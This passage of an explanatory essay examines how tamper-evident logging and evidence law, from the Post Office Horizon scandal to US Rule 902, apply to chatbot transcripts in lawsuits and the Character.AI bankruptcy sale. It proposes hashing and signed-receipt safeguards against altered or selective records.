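The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In the first version of Horizon, they could make an inserted transaction look as if it came from the branch. The Post Office had long denied that this was possible. It was hard to establish how often Fujitsu had used this access, because for several years the logs showed when privileged staff logged on and off but not what they changed.

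In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of the convictions. Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, reports that by October 2026 the authorities had settled 87% of compensation claims, at a cost of more than £1.7 billion.

### Errors and alterations

Software errors and remote alterations are different harms, although people often discuss them together. At Dalmellington, Horizon stored a false record from the start and nobody altered anything, so an append-only log would have preserved the £24,000 error.

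| | Software error | Alteration by the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A fault that nobody intended | A person with access, perhaps trying to repair something |
| What a tamper-evident log reveals | Nothing wrong | A change, if the log already held the original |
| What the subpostmaster needs | Reports of known bugs, and a separate record such as a delivery note | A log of who made each entry |

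There is much stronger evidence that errors harmed subpostmasters than that alterations to their accounts did. The court established that Fujitsu could change accounts, but not that its staff had set out to incriminate anyone. In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. One option was for Fujitsu to write a corrective figure into each branch's accounts. The meeting note records a warning about moral implications if the Post Office changed a branch's data without telling the branch.

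Remote access mattered even in branches where Fujitsu never used it. Because an engineer could add a transaction in the branch's name, the accounts alone could not prove that the subpostmaster had made every entry. To rule out a software bug or an engineer's entry, someone had to examine systems that subpostmasters could not see.

### The presumption that computers work correctly

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* objects that the defendant is unlikely to find such evidence without access to the system.

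Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the prosecution to show that the computer that produced its evidence had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission. Green (2023) suggests in *Computer says guilty* that the Post Office's prosecutions would have gone differently if section 69 had still been in force. It might have helped, but Fujitsu employees gave statements vouching for Horizon anyway, and courts accepted them. Similar statements would probably have satisfied section 69 in many cases.

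In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A court could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but it would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable.

The main objection is that almost all evidence now passes through a computer, so proving that each computer works could slow down every trial. The amendment partly met this objection by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, also cited comparisons that the minister, Baroness Levitt, had sent him. France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication under a strict statutory process.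 He pointed out that these countries' criminal justice systems had not stopped working.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, trusting Levitt to pursue the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence, aimed at encouraging compliance with the existing conditions for admitting it. But the committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not amend the relevant part of the rules.

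The presumption therefore seems to be intact in December 2026, almost 20 months after the government's call for evidence closed. New procedure rules might not be enough to remove it. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June record members agreeing that the rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the same limit probably applies.

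Most disputes with a chatbot company would be civil cases, which have separate rules. Hansard records Arbuthnot asking the government to look at those as well. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch or misinformation could make their case without proper access to the system.

Strictly, the presumption that a computer was working correctly covers only malfunctions. A computer that faithfully stores an edited transcript is working correctly, so a user who suspects an alteration has to prove that someone changed the transcript.

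### What a chatbot user can produce

Suppose Maya asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. It says yes, and she becomes ill. But in the company's records, the chatbot warned her not to. Maya can support her version in several ways, and the company can challenge each of them.

| Maya's evidence | Likely challenge |
|---|---|
| A screenshot | She could have edited the image or cropped out a warning |
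| An exported file | She could have changed the text after downloading it |
| The company's reply to a request for her data | She could have changed her copy, though the company can compare it with its own |
| Her phone, examined by an expert | The app may have stored little of the conversation |

A reply to an access request is the hardest evidence for the company to dismiss, because the company wrote it. But if somebody altered the record before Maya asked for it, the reply will contain the altered version, and her request will have produced evidence for the company's case.

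Maya can strengthen an export as evidence by having an outside service timestamp its hash the same day. The timestamp would show that the file existed before the dispute, when she had much less reason to invent an answer. If the company emails her the data as an attachment, its mail server's signature may also cover the file. An email with a link to a download page is weaker evidence because the signature covers only the link.

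The company's version is also a file that someone could have edited. A judge may still give it more weight because it comes from a system the company uses every day, while Maya has only her own copy.

### Chat records in individual lawsuits

TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The total is probably higher because much lawsuit evidence never becomes public.

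In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, rely on ChatGPT conversations they found on his phone. OpenAI answered that their complaint quoted the chats selectively and left out context, not that the quotes were forged, and it gave the court transcripts under seal. Hashes could have shown that each quoted message was genuine, but not whether the selection was fair. A family without the phone would have had to ask OpenAI for the conversations.

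Chat records can also be used against someone who is not suing the chatbot's maker. A teenager known as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. He settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. A partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan said the messages did not affect the outcome.

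More such cases are coming. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new suits by individuals in San Francisco. The organisation behind the suits expects them to join a coordinated proceeding that already includes many earlier ones. A judge overseeing such a proceeding could order OpenAI to hash the records of every plaintiff's account and file the roots with the court. This would expose any later changes to the records, though not earlier ones, and the plaintiffs would not have to win the same order one case at a time.

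### Certified records and matching hashes

In American courts, a party normally has to show that an exhibit is what the party claims it is, often by calling a witness. Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists exhibits that need no such witness. Two additions from 2017 cover electronic evidence.

Rule 902(13) covers a record from an electronic process or system if a qualified person certifies in writing that the process or system produces accurate results. For example, an engineer at the chatbot company could explain how its logging system works and certify that Maya's transcript came from it.

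Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, a storage medium or a file. An examiner usually hashes the original and the copy and certifies that the hashes match. If Maya paid an expert to copy her phone, the expert could certify the copy this way.

Under both rules, the party must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. The other side can still dispute that the record is authentic, or argue that its contents are false or irrelevant.

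This is better for Maya than a presumption, because someone has to sign a statement about the system. However, the qualified person can be the company's own employee, much as Fujitsu's staff vouched for Horizon. Matching hashes also show only that the copy matched the source when it was made. If somebody edited the company's database on Monday and the examiner copied it on Tuesday, the hashes would still match.

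These rules bind federal courts. Most of the suits that Bernard and Hendrix describe are in state courts, which have their own rules, though some resemble the federal ones.

A committee of judges and lawyers is considering further changes, including a proposed Rule 707 that it reviewed at its May meeting (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The rule would apply the tests for expert evidence to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would do little for Maya, because she wants to prove what the chatbot told her, not that its answer was correct. The committee is also still studying deepfakes.

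### When the records get a new owner

The company holding a user's records may also change. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

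The buyer was less than three weeks old when the auction took place. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret. The judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) points out that the chats would move without users being asked again, and that promises about their privacy end when the sale closes. Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It argues, fairly, that the information has to move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

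Forty-two attorneys general have moved to block the sale over children's privacy. They say the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an earlier standard sale contract omitted all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. The court plans to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

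If a conversation from 2025 has changed by 2027, after the sale, the user will not know whether Character.AI changed it, the buyer changed it, or the transfer damaged it. The standard contract offered the assets "as is", so a buyer may be unwilling to vouch for old records. If the engineers who ran the logging system have left, it may be hard to find a qualified person to certify those records under Rule 902(13).

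Signatures would not solve this by themselves, because a buyer that acquires the signing key can sign a new transcript with an old date. Before the sale closes, the company could:

1. hash the records of each account and build a Merkle tree over all the accounts
2. file the root with the bankruptcy court
3. destroy the old signing key, so that the buyer has to use a new one

A user who saved a copy of their records and an inclusion proof could later show that the records had changed after the sale. The judge could make these steps a condition of the sale.

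Character.AI has promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. The company did not explain in its announcement what will happen to those data. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that a family needs for a lawsuit, so the company should offer families a copy first.

### What can still go wrong with a sound log

Even if nobody can rewrite a log unnoticed, an entry may have been wrong or missing from the start. A signed receipt for every exchange, as in transcripts that both sides sign, would let the user's device immediately detect an answer that was missing or recorded incorrectly. The company would have to issue the receipts, and an independent developer should make the software that checks them. The company would also have to provide attestation for anything the device cannot check, such as the model version.

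An employee could also alter an answer before the company hashes it. Fujitsu's staff had a similar opportunity because they could insert transactions that appeared to come from a branch. Separate signing keys would prevent this kind of impersonation if staff could not use the key on the user's device. The company would also have to send its roots to an outside witness at short, fixed intervals, and the witness should publicly report any delay.

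Selective disclosure needs a different remedy, because every message in a misleading excerpt can be genuine. The company could number the messages and include the total under the signed root. Anyone who received messages 12 to 14 of a 60-message conversation would then know 57 were missing. US federal courts already let a party demand the rest of a statement when fairness requires it, but the party has to know there is more. Judges could require numbered excerpts from both sides, since users can leave out messages as easily as companies can.

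An operator that controls both the log and the keys can still forge a complete history unless outsiders hold the roots. Preferably, outsiders would also hold at least one of the keys needed to sign them. Companies have some reason to accept this arrangement, because an honest company could then prove that it had not altered a disputed answer. Companies with something to hide are the least likely to adopt it voluntarily, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

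The last risk comes from records that a company derives from conversations. Some chatbots keep summaries of information about a user, and companies run software that flags dangerous messages. OpenAI's staff can review flagged conversations and contact the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. TechSpot describes a Florida case in which OpenAI told the FBI that a user, Darren Zhou, had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation.

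In that case the warning led to a conviction, but software also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a million, a billion conversations would produce about 1,000 false flags. If a novelist asked how a poison works, the software might add the note "interested in poisoning people" to her record. Her conversation would still match its hash, and the false note could also have a valid hash.

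To make such a note open to challenge, the company could log

e = H(h₁ ∥ h₂ ∥ … ∥ hₖ ∥ v ∥ z)

where h₁ to hₖ are the hashes of the messages that the software used, v is the software's version and z is the note or flag. An investigator could then check which messages led to it and run the same version again. If the software had read only the question about poison and not the chapter that came with it, the missing hash would show this.

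The company would also have to include derived records in exports and in replies to access requests, and data protection authorities could press it to do so. If the novelist asks for her data and receives only her conversations, she won't know there is a note to dispute. There is a good argument against showing people safety flags immediately, because a dangerous user could learn how to avoid them or discover that the police are involved. In those cases, the company could delay disclosure and let an independent reviewer see the flags in the meantime.
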